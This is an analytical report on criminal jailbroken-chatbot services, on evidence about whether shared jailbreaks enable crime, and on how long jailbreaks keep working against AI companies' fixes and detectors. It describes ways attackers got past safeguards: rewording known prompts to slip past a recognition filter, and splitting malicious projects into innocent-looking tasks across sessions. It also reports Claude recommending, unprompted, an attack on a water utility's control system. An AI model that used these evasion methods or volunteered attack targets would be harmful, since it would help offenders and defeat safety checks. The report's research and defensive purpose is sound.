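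The product, AI Pentest Checker, scans websites for security flaws and writes a report in under ten minutes. A jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 assesses the most serious flaws, and GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, helps write the reports. Fourteen conventional scanning tools do much of the rest. The jailbreak is one component of a larger system, and the customer doesn't talk to a chatbot. It's hard to tell how much the jailbreak adds, because the conventional tools could find many flaws without it.

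No price is known for the platform. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and was looking for partners to help make money from it, so Maor's description of it as "fully productized" seems premature. Trim also reported buying access to Claude from an unauthorised reseller for $4.

Maor's account relies mainly on Trim's own forum posts and describes no test of the product. Trim said the product used modified instructions leaked from Anthropic's Fable 5. Maor treats this as very serious, arguing that such instructions are the main thing that stops the model from helping criminals. But knowing the instructions wouldn't remove Fable 5's classifiers or its training to refuse.

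#### Luciferus

Luciferus, which Sophos found on a hacking forum in August 2026, is a subscription chatbot marketed as answering without moral restrictions. The forum advertisement lists plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month, but the service's website lists them at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Markovic notes that Sophos had no explanation for the difference. Each website price is about 63% of the matching forum price, so the seller may have applied a single discount or exchange rate to all three.

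The seller of Luciferus claims to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters (the values that a model learns in training). Sophos couldn't confirm this and thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Using the cheapest plan, Sophos researchers made one request for malware and received source code. This shows that Luciferus will attempt a forbidden request, but the researchers didn't run the code, so the test doesn't show whether it works.

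#### Kriminal

Kriminal sells access openly on the ordinary web, with a free plan and four paid ones from $12.99 to $99 a month. Its operators deny that it is a jailbreak on top of another company's model. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that their denial is almost certainly false.

ThreatDown's researchers read the code that the website sends to every visitor's browser. The code lists xAI's Grok as the main engine and Mistral and Llama models for specialised tasks, with links to the pages where the operators top up their accounts. Kriminal also offers Claude for long documents at 15 cents a message, compared with 10 cents for Grok, but the code doesn't show how Kriminal gets access to Claude.

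This is much better evidence than a forum post, because the operators had no obvious reason to plant it. The researchers also asked the chatbot what it was, and it said it was Grok 4. ThreatDown rightly treats that answer as only suggestive, since operators can make a chatbot give any answer they like. The code lists versions of Grok 3, so the two sources indicate the same company but different models.

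Kriminal, which ThreatDown calls one of the most popular criminal AI tools, advertises 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages on its website, or eight messages per user. At 10 cents each, those messages would be worth $1,840, though subscribers may have paid for far more messages than they sent. Even by its own numbers, Kriminal looks like a service that many people try and few use regularly.

### How far to trust the security companies

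All three accounts come from companies that sell protection against cybercrime, and frightening findings help them sell it. ThreatDown's article ends with an advertisement for a longer report that warns readers they have "six months to prepare". Van Wegberg and colleagues complained of "somewhat alarmist language" in industry reports as early as 2018.

The incentive probably affects the choice of cases and adjectives more than the facts that outsiders can check. Anyone could have read Kriminal's code while the site was up, and a company caught inventing the code would lose customers. Claims about popularity, trends and danger are harder to check, so they deserve more suspicion. In *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, Ticong (2026) relays a finding by another company, Trellix, about how sellers market MessiahGPT to criminals. Such advertising shows what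 sellers think people will buy, but it is poor evidence of what the product can do.

News coverage can leave out the original researchers' caution. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes Kriminal's answers about itself as independent corroboration, a stronger claim than ThreatDown made about them.

Security companies sometimes publish reassuring results. In November 2023, Sophos reported that some cybercriminals were sceptical of AI, but it released that report alongside another on how AI could enable huge scams. Academics can use dramatic language too, and the *Malla* study calls WormGPT's $28,000 "staggering".

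Rapid7 finds that most criminal AI services in 2026 repackage existing models, and ReliaQuest reports that forum members are switching from branded criminal chatbots to jailbroken mainstream models and uncensored open-weight ones. In an academic study, Lin and colleagues had found the same kinds of products in 2023 by examining how they were built.

### What a price says about safeguards

A $12.99 subscription doesn't necessarily prove that safeguards are weak, though some might argue that sellers would have to charge more if jailbreaking a model were difficult.

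A seller can spread the cost of finding a jailbreak over many customers. Suppose a jailbreak works for a month and costs $15,000 to find, the low end of what a forum member said Claude's developer had offered for one. The seller could cover that cost by charging 1,500 subscribers $10 each, but with only 50 subscribers would have to charge $300 each. If the market is large, a jailbreak can therefore sell at a low price even when safeguards are strong.

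The known markets look small, however. At $15,000 a month, new jailbreaks would have cost a seller about $27,000 over the eight weeks for which WormGPT's income is known, nearly all of that income. Services of that size can't be paying close to the developers' price. They must be using cheap or free jailbreaks, choosing models with weaker safeguards, running open-weight models, or not delivering what they sell. Only the first two would show that a mainstream model's safeguards are weak.

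Other factors keep prices down. Customers pay less because they risk being defrauded, sellers cut their costs by using stolen or resold accounts, and free open-weight models limit what anyone will pay for jailbroken ones. Better safeguards could even lower the price of a jailbroken service by making it less reliable.

A more informative measure would be the premium, meaning the price of jailbroken access minus the price of ordinary access to the same model. Suppose a message costs 2 cents from the AI company and 10 cents from a reseller. The 8-cent premium covers the jailbreak, the seller's other costs and the profit. If the premium rose to 20 cents just after the company improved its safeguards, while premiums for other models stayed the same, that would be fairly good evidence that the improvement worked.

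Comparing total prices between models is much less useful. Kriminal charges 50% more for Claude than for Grok, which might mean that Claude is harder to jailbreak, or just that it costs more to use. To find out which, researchers would need to buy from the same sellers repeatedly and check that each purchase ran on the model they had paid for.

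## Whether shared jailbreaks lead to crime and harm

The market for jailbroken chatbots shows that some people will pay for forbidden answers, but not whether they use them to commit crimes. Researchers who read cybercrime forums have found little sign that AI is turning beginners into capable offenders. Over the same period, AI companies have published cases in which one person or a small group used AI to attack dozens of organisations.

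### The lowered-barrier argument

The usual case for worrying about shared jailbreaks runs roughly as follows:

1. Working jailbreaks are easy to find.
2. A jailbroken model gives useful help with crime.
3. The lack of such help was what held many would-be offenders back.
4. So as jailbreaks spread, more people commit crimes.

Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that "AI lowers the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime". Some offenders agree. Dupont and colleagues quote a forum member with some experience who said AI "democratises crime, and not just a little". This person found AI a huge time-saver but worried about what a beginner could do with it.

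The conclusion follows only if the three premises are true of the same models and the same people. If easy jailbreaks work only on weak models, and only experts can make good use of strong models, each premise is partly true but together they don't support the conclusion.

The argument also applies only to help that a model would normally refuse. A scammer doesn't need a jailbreak to get a chatbot to correct the grammar in a friendly email or fix an ordinary programming error, so evidence that criminals use AI doesn't by itself show that jailbreaks cause crime.

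### Finding a jailbreak that works

Anyone can find the text of a jailbreak, but it is harder to find one that still works on a leading model, and forum members have complained about this since late 2024. Hughes and colleagues saw the discussion turn to jailbreaks for open-weight models, which their makers can't patch. But these models gave worse answers, ran slowly and needed powerful hardware.

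Other people chose mainstream models they thought had weaker safeguards. Of the 2025 threads Dupont and colleagues read, 61 discussed legal AI products. ChatGPT came up in 32, DeepSeek in 17, Claude in 12 and Grok in 11. Members liked DeepSeek because it seemed to refuse less, and often described Claude as harder to jailbreak. These are impressions, not test results, and newer versions have since replaced these models.

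A user who settles for a weaker model can get less useful help, as a case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows. A researcher outside the US spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early, or help someone create one. Classifiers blocked it on the stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help, and doesn't claim that the researcher meant any harm.

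Switching can also take very little effort. In another of the company's cases, an unauthorised platform for life scientists used a competitor's more permissive model for the biology questions that Claude would refuse. The first premise is therefore true of some models, and how much that matters depends on how capable those models are.

### How much the help is worth to a beginner

Hughes and colleagues ran the largest test of the second premise. They searched a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT" and "Claude", and found 97,895 threads. They read 3,203 of these, including 300 chosen at random and another 300 chosen from across the topics their software had identified. A language model selected the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about coding with AI.

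The model chose four fifths of the sample, and the researchers found its choices unrepresentative. About one in five were irrelevant, and the rest gave far too much weight to long discussions of AI coding. But a sample tilted towards people who code with AI should include more success stories than usual, so it is striking that the researchers found so few.

Members were very interested in "dark AI", the chatbots that sellers advertise for crime. They asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted conversations in which a chatbot discussed crime freely, though mostly in general terms. Many who reviewed the products didn't find them very useful. Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that beginners had used them successfully to learn or to make working tools. In 2024, people who said they had built one well-known product withdrew it and told a forum that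 it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

Mainstream models got better reviews, but mainly for ordinary programming, which many members did in legitimate jobs or as a hobby. Several members warned that users had to know enough to spot the model's mistakes. When one member posted a method for hiding malware from antivirus software with a chatbot's help, a more experienced one replied that security analysts would have little work to do if this was the next generation of malware.

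The researchers later extended their search from December 2025 to July 10, 2026, which raised the number of matching threads from about 98,000 to 175,290. The search words are broad and the archive may have grown, but some of the increase is probably real, since forum members took up Claude for coding in large numbers from January. In the 575 threads the researchers read from the new sample, beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI, and people who finished a project often announced it proudly and then found that they couldn't make money from it.

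The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* sums up the team's message to industry as "don't panic yet" and reports that safeguards on the major chatbots are having "significant effects in reducing harm". The researchers didn't measure harm, however, so the study supports only the narrower claim that forum members find safeguards frustrating.

Dupont and colleagues read far fewer threads, but they reached forums that Hughes and colleagues couldn't. At least 73 of their 163 threads came from forums that vet their members. Scepticism about AI's value made up 8.8% of the themes they coded, compared with 12.8% for jailbreaking. That is a large share, given that they searched specifically for malicious uses of AI.

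The threads they studied mentioned 27 criminal AI products, but only six came up more than twice. Members had more ideas for scams than for malware. Some discussed practising manipulation on a chatbot before trying it on a person, or having AI suggest arguments to call-centre scammers while they talked to a victim. This fits the researchers' view that criminal use of AI was still experimental in the first half of 2025.

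Experienced offenders also have reasons to downplay AI. One member argued that good malware still required advanced knowledge, then wondered whether they were just "trying to protect my job".

Hughes and colleagues also treat the lack of advertising as evidence that beginners aren't succeeding with AI. If they were, the researchers would expect somebody to be selling them guides and services, as happened with earlier innovations. This is reasonable, since people on these forums readily advertise almost anything. But the researchers also noticed that talk of mass-producing articles with AI peaked early and then declined, and they suggest that this was because members had learned to do it well. A lack of discussion can therefore mean either that a method failed or that it became routine. Article writing did begin with a burst of shared successes, which malware never had, but someone who found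 a profitable method and kept it private would produce no such burst.

### Whether lack of help was the obstacle

The third premise is the weakest for cybercrime, because many offenders already avoided writing their own malware before chatbots could do it for them. Beginners could get ready-made scripts, free or for a fee, and rent whole services. According to Hughes and colleagues, technical skill matters much less to these businesses than hacker culture suggests. Offenders also have to manage customers, run servers without attracting attention and turn the proceeds into usable money.

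Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, offer a way to check where in a crime AI is useful. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a Reddit-like forum on the anonymous Tor network, covering February 2018 to January 2026. They divided fraud into six stages, assigned each community to one of them, and counted the posts and comments that contained AI-related terms:

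| Stage | What members discuss | AI mentions | Share of posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and infrastructure | 682 | 1.04% |
| Acquisition | Stolen card details and other data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods, including refund fraud | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Fraud against banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering the proceeds | 5 | 0.04% |

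Only 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30% of the total, mentioned AI. The monthly number rose about twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT, but it had started at fewer than two.

Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has entered the first three stages but barely reached the last three. They put the share of AI discussion in the first three at 86% in the text but 97% in a table. Neither figure means much on its own, because the communities in those stages wrote 91% of everything in the data.

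The rates in the last column are more informative, and they suggest a different divide, between the hacking community and all the others. The hacking community wrote 18% of the content but made 62% of the AI mentions. The other communities rarely mentioned AI, and people who forged documents brought it up as often as people who discussed fraud methods. The rate was a little lower in the bank fraud and laundering communities, which together mentioned AI eight times. At the average rate for the five stages other than hacking, they would have mentioned it about 24 times. The bank fraud community first mentioned AI 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the laundering community first did so after 27 months.

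The counts are certainly too low, because the list of terms omits DeepSeek, which was second only to ChatGPT in the threads that Dupont and colleagues read, and the word "AI" on its own. A post that said "I got AI to write the letter" wouldn't have been counted. These omissions would affect every stage, so they probably don't explain the difference between stages. The study is also weak evidence about jailbreaking in particular, since at most 77 matches fell into the category that included it.

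If AI mainly helps with the first stage of a fraud, its effect on crime depends on why the later stages are difficult. Suppose a beginner has a 20% chance of getting through each of three stages: obtaining a tool, using it on a victim and collecting the money. Only 0.8% of beginners would get through all three. If a jailbroken model raised the chance of passing the first stage to 80%, 3.2% would succeed, which is four times as many. About 97% would still fail, and they might well post complaints about it on forums.

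But the last stage might depend on something in short supply, such as people willing to move stolen money through their own bank accounts. The newcomers would then compete with existing criminals for the few helpers available, and total crime might hardly rise. Victims can be in short supply too. Some romance scammers said on the forums that lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead, and that the rest had become more suspicious.

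Nobody has shown which of these accounts is more accurate. Hughes and colleagues found that AI made the most difference in businesses that already relied on high volume and small profits, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams. Members shared a method for producing e-books with ChatGPT and selling them, and such schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. Much of this needs no jailbreak, since a chatbot will help anyone write an e-book.

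### What AI companies have caught

Unlike forum researchers, AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, and some of what they report fits the forum evidence well. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes offenders adding AI to their existing methods. One organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, used it to try to work faster and make fewer errors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) mentions Russian-language groups trying to improve malware components. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that offenders typically combined AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and that some used several companies' models.

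Anthropic's cases are more alarming. In one from 2025, criminals used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. The company's September 2026 report covers the period from December 2025 to August 2026 and includes these:

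- A French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got inside at least 14. The hacktivist also built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records, which let people look up supporters of a political movement by name.
- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
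- A Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it.

Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The cases are good evidence that AI can now do much of the work in a serious crime, but weaker evidence that it lowers the skill needed to commit one, partly because most of these people don't look like beginners. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company.

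A person who works alone may still be skilled. AI can save a capable attacker the cost of hiring a team, or it can supply knowledge that the attacker lacks. The cases show the first effect much more clearly, but there is some evidence of the second. Anthropic reports that attackers often didn't understand the systems they had broken into and left the details to the AI.

ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) may describe a closer match. Early in 2026, an attacker with no background in industrial control systems targeted a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Claude had found the utility's control system during a wider search, without being asked to, and recommended attacking it. The attack failed. The attacker might have been an experienced hacker who knew nothing about water plants. The story also comes from an advertisement for a longer report.

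It is also unclear whether shared jailbreaks played any part in these crimes. In the cases where Anthropic explains how people got past Claude's safeguards, they mostly did it by hiding what they were doing. Someone building spyware to use against people in Iran first made openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine out of ten. The safeguards worked less consistently once the person broke the project into innocent-looking tasks and spread them over several sessions. A group developing guided weapons in northern Yemen also hid its purpose and split up the work. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why.

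A series of disguised requests like this is a jailbreak, but people can easily think of it without joining a community. Trim's guide to jailbreaking Claude was a shared jailbreak, but the main evidence of its effects is Trim's own posts. To connect a shared jailbreak to a crime, an investigator would need to find the forum's text, or a recognisable adaptation of it, in the offender's conversations with the model.

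Some offenders also relied on stolen access. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI account. This hid the campaign's requests among those of the real owners.

Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse". They are the most notable ones, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens. The company also has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and its investigators alert. Outside researchers have reacted in different ways to its earlier report on Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Dupont and colleagues call it thorough and point out that it describes how the model's errors hindered the hackers. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate.

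### Sexual images

Sexual images of people who never consented to them need separate treatment because making and sharing the image is itself the harm, whereas a thief with a stolen card number still has to turn it into money. The third premise is much more plausible here, since many people who would make such an image probably couldn't have produced a convincing one without AI.

The forum studies are a poor guide to this kind of abuse. Dupont and colleagues left it out as peripheral to their question, though they call the harm well documented. Hughes and colleagues included it, describing an advertisement from spring 2023 that offered to turn pictures of any woman into nudes for $1 each, with discounts for larger orders.

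Hughes and colleagues argue that if people paid for this service, safeguards must have been stopping at least some of them from making the pictures themselves. They suggest tracking the price over time to measure how well the safeguards work. A price of $1 was not much of a barrier, but buyers also had to find the seller and give money and a photograph to a criminal, which would have put off many people who might have used an ordinary app.

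Hughes and colleagues cite research which found that groups devoted to child sexual abuse material retrain AI models, partly to get around the models' built-in restrictions. Unlike a jailbreak prompt, retraining changes the model itself. Once someone shares a retrained model, others can use it without the skill to make their own.

In early 2026, people used the image generator in xAI's Grok to make sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent, which led to calls to ban X, the social network Grok is part of. According to Hughes and colleagues, the generator had been openly promoted as allowing sexual content with very few restrictions. Users needed little or no circumvention, so they did not have to learn a jailbreak from others.

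The episode suggests that safeguards can prevent a lot of this abuse even if a determined person can get past them. In 2023, someone who wanted such an image generally needed some skill or a seller, while in 2026 an untrained user could make one on a site that already had an audience. The publicity and the existing audience probably encouraged people too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safeguards. Counting abusive images before and after each change to Grok's restrictions would better show how much the restrictions mattered.

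A shared jailbreak for an image generator would therefore do the most damage if it were almost as easy to use as Grok was. One that required an hour's work and special software would mostly help people already determined. Hughes and colleagues consider this kind of harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime.

### How both could be right

The forum studies and the companies' cases contradict each other less than they seem to. Suppose 100,000 people try to use AI for crime, and 100 of them manage something they couldn't have done before. If each person starts one forum thread, researchers who read 3,200 threads at random should expect to find about three of the successes. An AI company could find all 100 in its logs and publish the ten most worrying. The researchers would report that almost nobody benefits, the company would report that a few people can now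 do serious damage, and both would be correct.

The successes would be even harder to find on an open forum, because people with a profitable method may share it only in closed groups or not at all. Sundriyal and colleagues likewise can't tell whether AI has had little effect on the later stages of fraud, hasn't reached them yet, or doesn't come up in semi-public discussion.

Companies also have incomplete information. They can't monitor people who run open-weight models, and they often can't track an offender after banning the account. If a company stops an attack early, it may never learn whether the attack would have worked.

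Timing explains some of the difference. The data from Dupont and colleagues end in July 2025 and the Dread data end in January 2026. Anthropic's latest cases run to August 2026 and often involve AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. But the extended forum study covers most of the same months and still found beginners struggling, so better models can't fully explain the difference.

Most of the evidence suggests that AI has mainly saved labour for people who could already program or hack. Forum members describe it this way, the offenders in OpenAI's cases added it to work they were already doing, and many of the attackers in Anthropic's cases seem to have been skilled already. This could still increase crime, because one capable person can now attack more victims. But shared jailbreaks probably matter less than they would if AI mainly lowered the barrier for unskilled people,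 since capable people can disguise their own requests.

Crime statistics can't yet show whether shared jailbreaks lead to crime. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures of more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of over $893 million. That is about a twentieth of the $16.6 billion lost to all cyber-enabled crime in 2024. Victims rarely know how a scammer wrote a message, let alone whether the scammer used a jailbreak, and many of the frauds might have happened anyway. AI could also increase crime in ways unrelated to jailbreaks. The University of Edinburgh reports that many forum members fear losing their day jobs in IT to AI, which could push some of them further into crime.

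AI companies are in the best position to study whether shared jailbreaks lead to crime. They could collect the jailbreaks that circulate in public, search their logs for them, and publish how many accounts used each one, how many got substantial help and how many went on to target a victim. Earlier requests from the same accounts would often show whether the person could already program. Privacy rules would limit what outsiders could check, but totals alone would show how many people tried and failed, which is the most obvious gap in the published cases.

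The period after a company blocks a popular jailbreak would be especially useful to study. If people who had copied the jailbreak stopped attacking victims while those who wrote their own requests continued, that would be strong evidence that the shared text had enabled the copiers' attacks. If the copiers moved to another model and continued, the jailbreak had probably been convenient but not necessary. The company would see only that they had left, so it would need help from its competitors to learn whether they had stopped or switched models.

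## How quickly defences fail and how long a jailbreak lasts

When an AI company blocks a popular jailbreak, the people who copied it have to wait until someone posts another that works. How often a shared jailbreak is available depends on how long that wait is and how long each new jailbreak lasts. AI companies don't appear to publish either figure. The evidence comes from a 2023 retest of old prompts, a partly simulated study of how well detectors work over time, complaints on cybercrime forums, and experts' attempts to break new models.

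### Five times that are easy to confuse

| Time | Starts when | Ends when | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert effort | A tester begins work | The tester has a working jailbreak | 6 hours |
| Time to first public jailbreak | The company releases the model | Someone posts a jailbreak that works on it | 19 days |
| Working life | Someone posts the jailbreak | It stops working on that model | 5 days |
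| Gap | The jailbreak stops working | Someone posts another that works | 10 days |
| Time online after failure | The jailbreak stops working | The last public copy disappears | 7 months |

In this example, one journalist could truthfully write that the safeguards lasted six hours, and another that they lasted 19 days. Someone who found the first jailbreak on a website six months later might assume it had worked all that time, though it worked for only five days.

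Expert effort is measured in working hours, while the other four are measured in calendar time. Testers who work with the company normally keep the jailbreaks they find private, so the company can fix them before anyone outside has used them. A short expert time suggests that a model is fairly easy to break, but it doesn't show that the public has a jailbreak for it.

Prompts that no longer work can stay online for a long time because nobody has much reason to delete them. Piet and colleagues found archived copies of JailbreakChat's list from as late as December 27, 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI's November update disabled most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues retested. These outdated prompts may even help the AI company, because if only one in ten prompts on a site still works, a visitor who picks at random will have to try about ten on average.

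### How often some jailbreak is working

Let L be the average working life of a public jailbreak and G the average gap before the next one. Each cycle lasts L + G days, and a jailbreak works for L of them. Over many cycles, the share of time when one is working is:

exposure = L / (L + G)

If the working life L is 5 days and the gap G is 10, exposure is 5/15, or one third. Exposure depends only on the ratio of L to G, so either halving L to 2.5 days or doubling G to 20 days would cut it to 20%. Faster fixes shorten the working life, while a model that is harder to break should lengthen the gap.

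The formula assumes that there is only one jailbreak at a time. If people instead have five techniques that each repeatedly work for 5 days and then fail for 10, in independent cycles, the chance that all five are failing on a given day is (2/3)⁵, or 13%. At least one works the other 87% of the time. If each technique worked for only 2.5 days per cycle, that figure would still be 67%. To reduce it to one third, the figure for a single technique that works for 5 days, the company would have to fix each jailbreak in about 20 hours.

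The techniques probably don't work and fail independently, though, so the estimate could be too high or too low. One update can disable many jailbreaks at once, especially if they rely on the same weakness. If all five techniques always worked and failed together, exposure would still be one third. But people have the most reason to look for a new jailbreak just after the old one fails, and someone with a spare may save it until then. If the five techniques took turns in this way, one of them could be working all the time.

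Exposure also has to be calculated separately for each model, because a jailbreak for one often fails on another. Gasmi and colleagues found limited transfer between the nine commercial models they tested. But a user who doesn't care which model answers has more chances. If three models were each exposed a third of the time, independently, at least one would be exposed about 70% of the time.

The real values of the working life L and the gap G are uncertain, and G is harder to find. Gasmi and colleagues write that new variants often appear within days of a fix, but they cite earlier work for this and didn't measure it. If L is 5 days, a G of 3 days would give an exposure of 63%, and a G of 30 days would give 14%.

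The formula also treats a jailbreak as either working or not, when many work only some of the time. And it leaves out secret jailbreaks, so exposure to people in closed groups could be much higher.

### OpenAI's November 2023 update

Shen and colleagues measured the effect of fixes directly by running the same jailbreaks on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. They used 55 prompts from the eleven large families and 129 from the smaller ones. These were the shares of forbidden questions that the model answered:

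| Version | No jailbreak | Large families: average | Large families: best prompt | Smaller families: average | Smaller families: best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 13 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 6 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The June version blocked almost none of the prompts that had worked in March. In November, the success rate fell below 10% for 39 of the 55 prompts from the large families (71%), including some that had been among the most effective.

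These dates suggest that a typical prompt posted in mid-February probably still worked in mid-June but not in early November, so it lasted roughly four to nine months. This estimate assumes that the ChatGPT website behaved like the dated versions OpenAI provided for software developers, but OpenAI could have added filters to the website earlier.

The column for questions asked without a jailbreak shows that the model hadn't become more cautious about the questions themselves. It answered about 42% of them without a jailbreak but only 10% with a well-known one. Shen and colleagues also tried the blocked prompts with harmless questions such as 1 + 1, and the model refused those too. They suspected that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks.

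Shen and colleagues found that a safeguard that recognises familiar wording was easy to get around by changing the wording. Changing 1% of the words raised the best success rate from 47.7% to 51.7%, changing 5% raised it to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%.

Those results are for the best prompts, and the average prompt recovered much less. Its success rate rose from 10.3% to 38.8% with 5% of the words changed, but only to 27.9% with 10% changed, perhaps because larger changes also damaged the parts that made the prompt work. Shen and colleagues report that it typically took fewer than ten altered versions to beat the original prompt, but the original was easy to beat because it hardly ever succeeded.

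The update therefore stopped many jailbreak prompts from working, but the ideas behind them still worked. Someone willing to edit a prompt and try again several times may have spent almost no time without a working jailbreak.

Three of the 129 prompts from smaller families, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November. OpenAI may have missed them because few people used them. If so, jailbreakers would have a good reason to avoid popular prompts. But with only three such prompts, chance could also explain why they still worked.

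Shen and colleagues also report that five jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that the earliest of these had been online for over 240 days. The success rates come from the March 2023 versions of both models, so the 240-day figure shows only how long the text had been public, not how long it had worked.

Jailbreakers seem to have responded to OpenAI's updates by writing longer prompts. Average prompt length peaked in June, September and November 2023, the months in which OpenAI released new versions with stronger safeguards. But length had little to do with success, as in Yu and colleagues' tests.

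### How detectors fall behind

Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its own refusals may lag months behind the latest jailbreaks. A company can update a separate jailbreak detector much more often. Piet and colleagues studied how quickly such a detector becomes outdated and how much of its lost performance regular retraining can recover.

Piet and colleagues tested the detector on their 3,900 dated jailbreaks from 2023 and 19,650 ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, so each prompt appeared about 40 times on average. The researchers attached a different harmful question each time to stop the detector from memorising the questions.

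The detector was a small language model trained on the first month of data to tell jailbreaks from ordinary requests. It missed only 0.2% of jailbreaks at first, but 5.5% nine months later.

Piet and colleagues then tried retraining the detector every week without human help. The detector labelled each week's requests as jailbreaks or ordinary requests, and the researchers added these labels to the training data as if they were all correct. In the last month, the original version caught 94.5% of jailbreaks and the retrained one caught 99.7%, with both set to flag 0.1% of ordinary requests by mistake. Over the whole period, retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as having people label every request.

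The low rate of false alarms matters because ordinary requests vastly outnumber jailbreaks. If 1,000 of every million requests are jailbreaks, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests would stop nearly 10,000 of them, about ten for each jailbreak it caught. At 0.1%, it would stop about 1,000, or one for each jailbreak.

Retraining doesn't always help, because a detector trained on its own labels also learns its own mistakes. When the first round of training covered only a week of data, monthly retraining barely helped. To reduce computation, Piet and colleagues also tried retraining the detector only on the half of the data it classified with the least confidence. This detector caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for one they never retrained.

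Retraining the detector on its own labels also failed to prepare it for new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested it on two types of machine-generated jailbreak that weren't in the 2023 data. Among the attempts that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one type and 14% of the other.

For this problem they built a second system, which they call active monitoring. It works in four steps:

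1. It looks for requests that have already produced a harmful answer.
2. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the question that came with it.
3. It combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful questions and sends them to a test model.
4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, it reports a universal jailbreak.

Active monitoring caught 51% of one unfamiliar type and 79% of the other. On the 2023 jailbreaks it did worse than the retrained detector, and it wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary requests. It also can't stop the first use of a jailbreak, because it needs a harmful answer to start from. Piet and colleagues argue that if a jailbreak becomes popular, active monitoring should catch a later use soon enough. If they are right, it would shorten the time that widely shared jailbreaks keep working but do much less about one used only once or twice.

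A detector that a company relies on would probably decay faster than the slow rate in the 2023 data. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and weren't trying to avoid it. In practice, people would notice which jailbreaks got through and share them. If a detector missed 5% of a varied collection because it never recognised a few of the prompts, it would miss nearly everything once everyone switched to those few.

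The slowness may also come partly from how Piet and colleagues simulated the data. Half of their simulated users chose prompts by total votes, which favours old prompts that the detector has already seen. The data also exclude jailbreaks that develop over several messages, which may change at a different speed.

### What forum members say about working lives

More recent evidence suggests that jailbreaks now stop working much sooner than they did in 2023. Hughes and colleagues report that since late 2024, members of cybercrime forums have complained that the jailbreaks they find usually work for only "a week or a few days". The 2023 tests suggest that typical prompts lasted for months.

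The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one comes from repeated tests and the other from users' impressions. Users usually find a jailbreak some time after it first appeared, so it seems to them to last less time than it did. If every jailbreak worked for ten days and users found each one at a random moment in that time, jailbreaks would seem to last five days on average.

Jailbreaks that work only some of the time could also seem to stop working sooner than they do. If a prompt succeeds 30% of the time, a user who tries it three times has a 34% chance of failing every time. Someone who got an answer on Monday and three refusals on Tuesday might wrongly conclude that the company had blocked the prompt overnight.

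These are also open forums, where AI companies can read the posts, so a jailbreak shared privately with a few friends may last much longer. But open forums are the right place to study how public sharing affects safety, and a large part of the decline is probably real. The jailbreaks posted there also became more elaborate in 2026, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the companies' fairly successful efforts to block them.

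They also argue that safeguards reduce crime on a large scale even when people can get around them fairly easily. A person who wants one forbidden answer may be happy with a jailbreak that works for a few days. A business that needs thousands of answers a month has to find a new jailbreak every week, at unpredictable times, and can't serve its customers in between. If each jailbreak worked for 5 days and was followed by a 10-day gap, the business would be unable to serve customers two days out of three.

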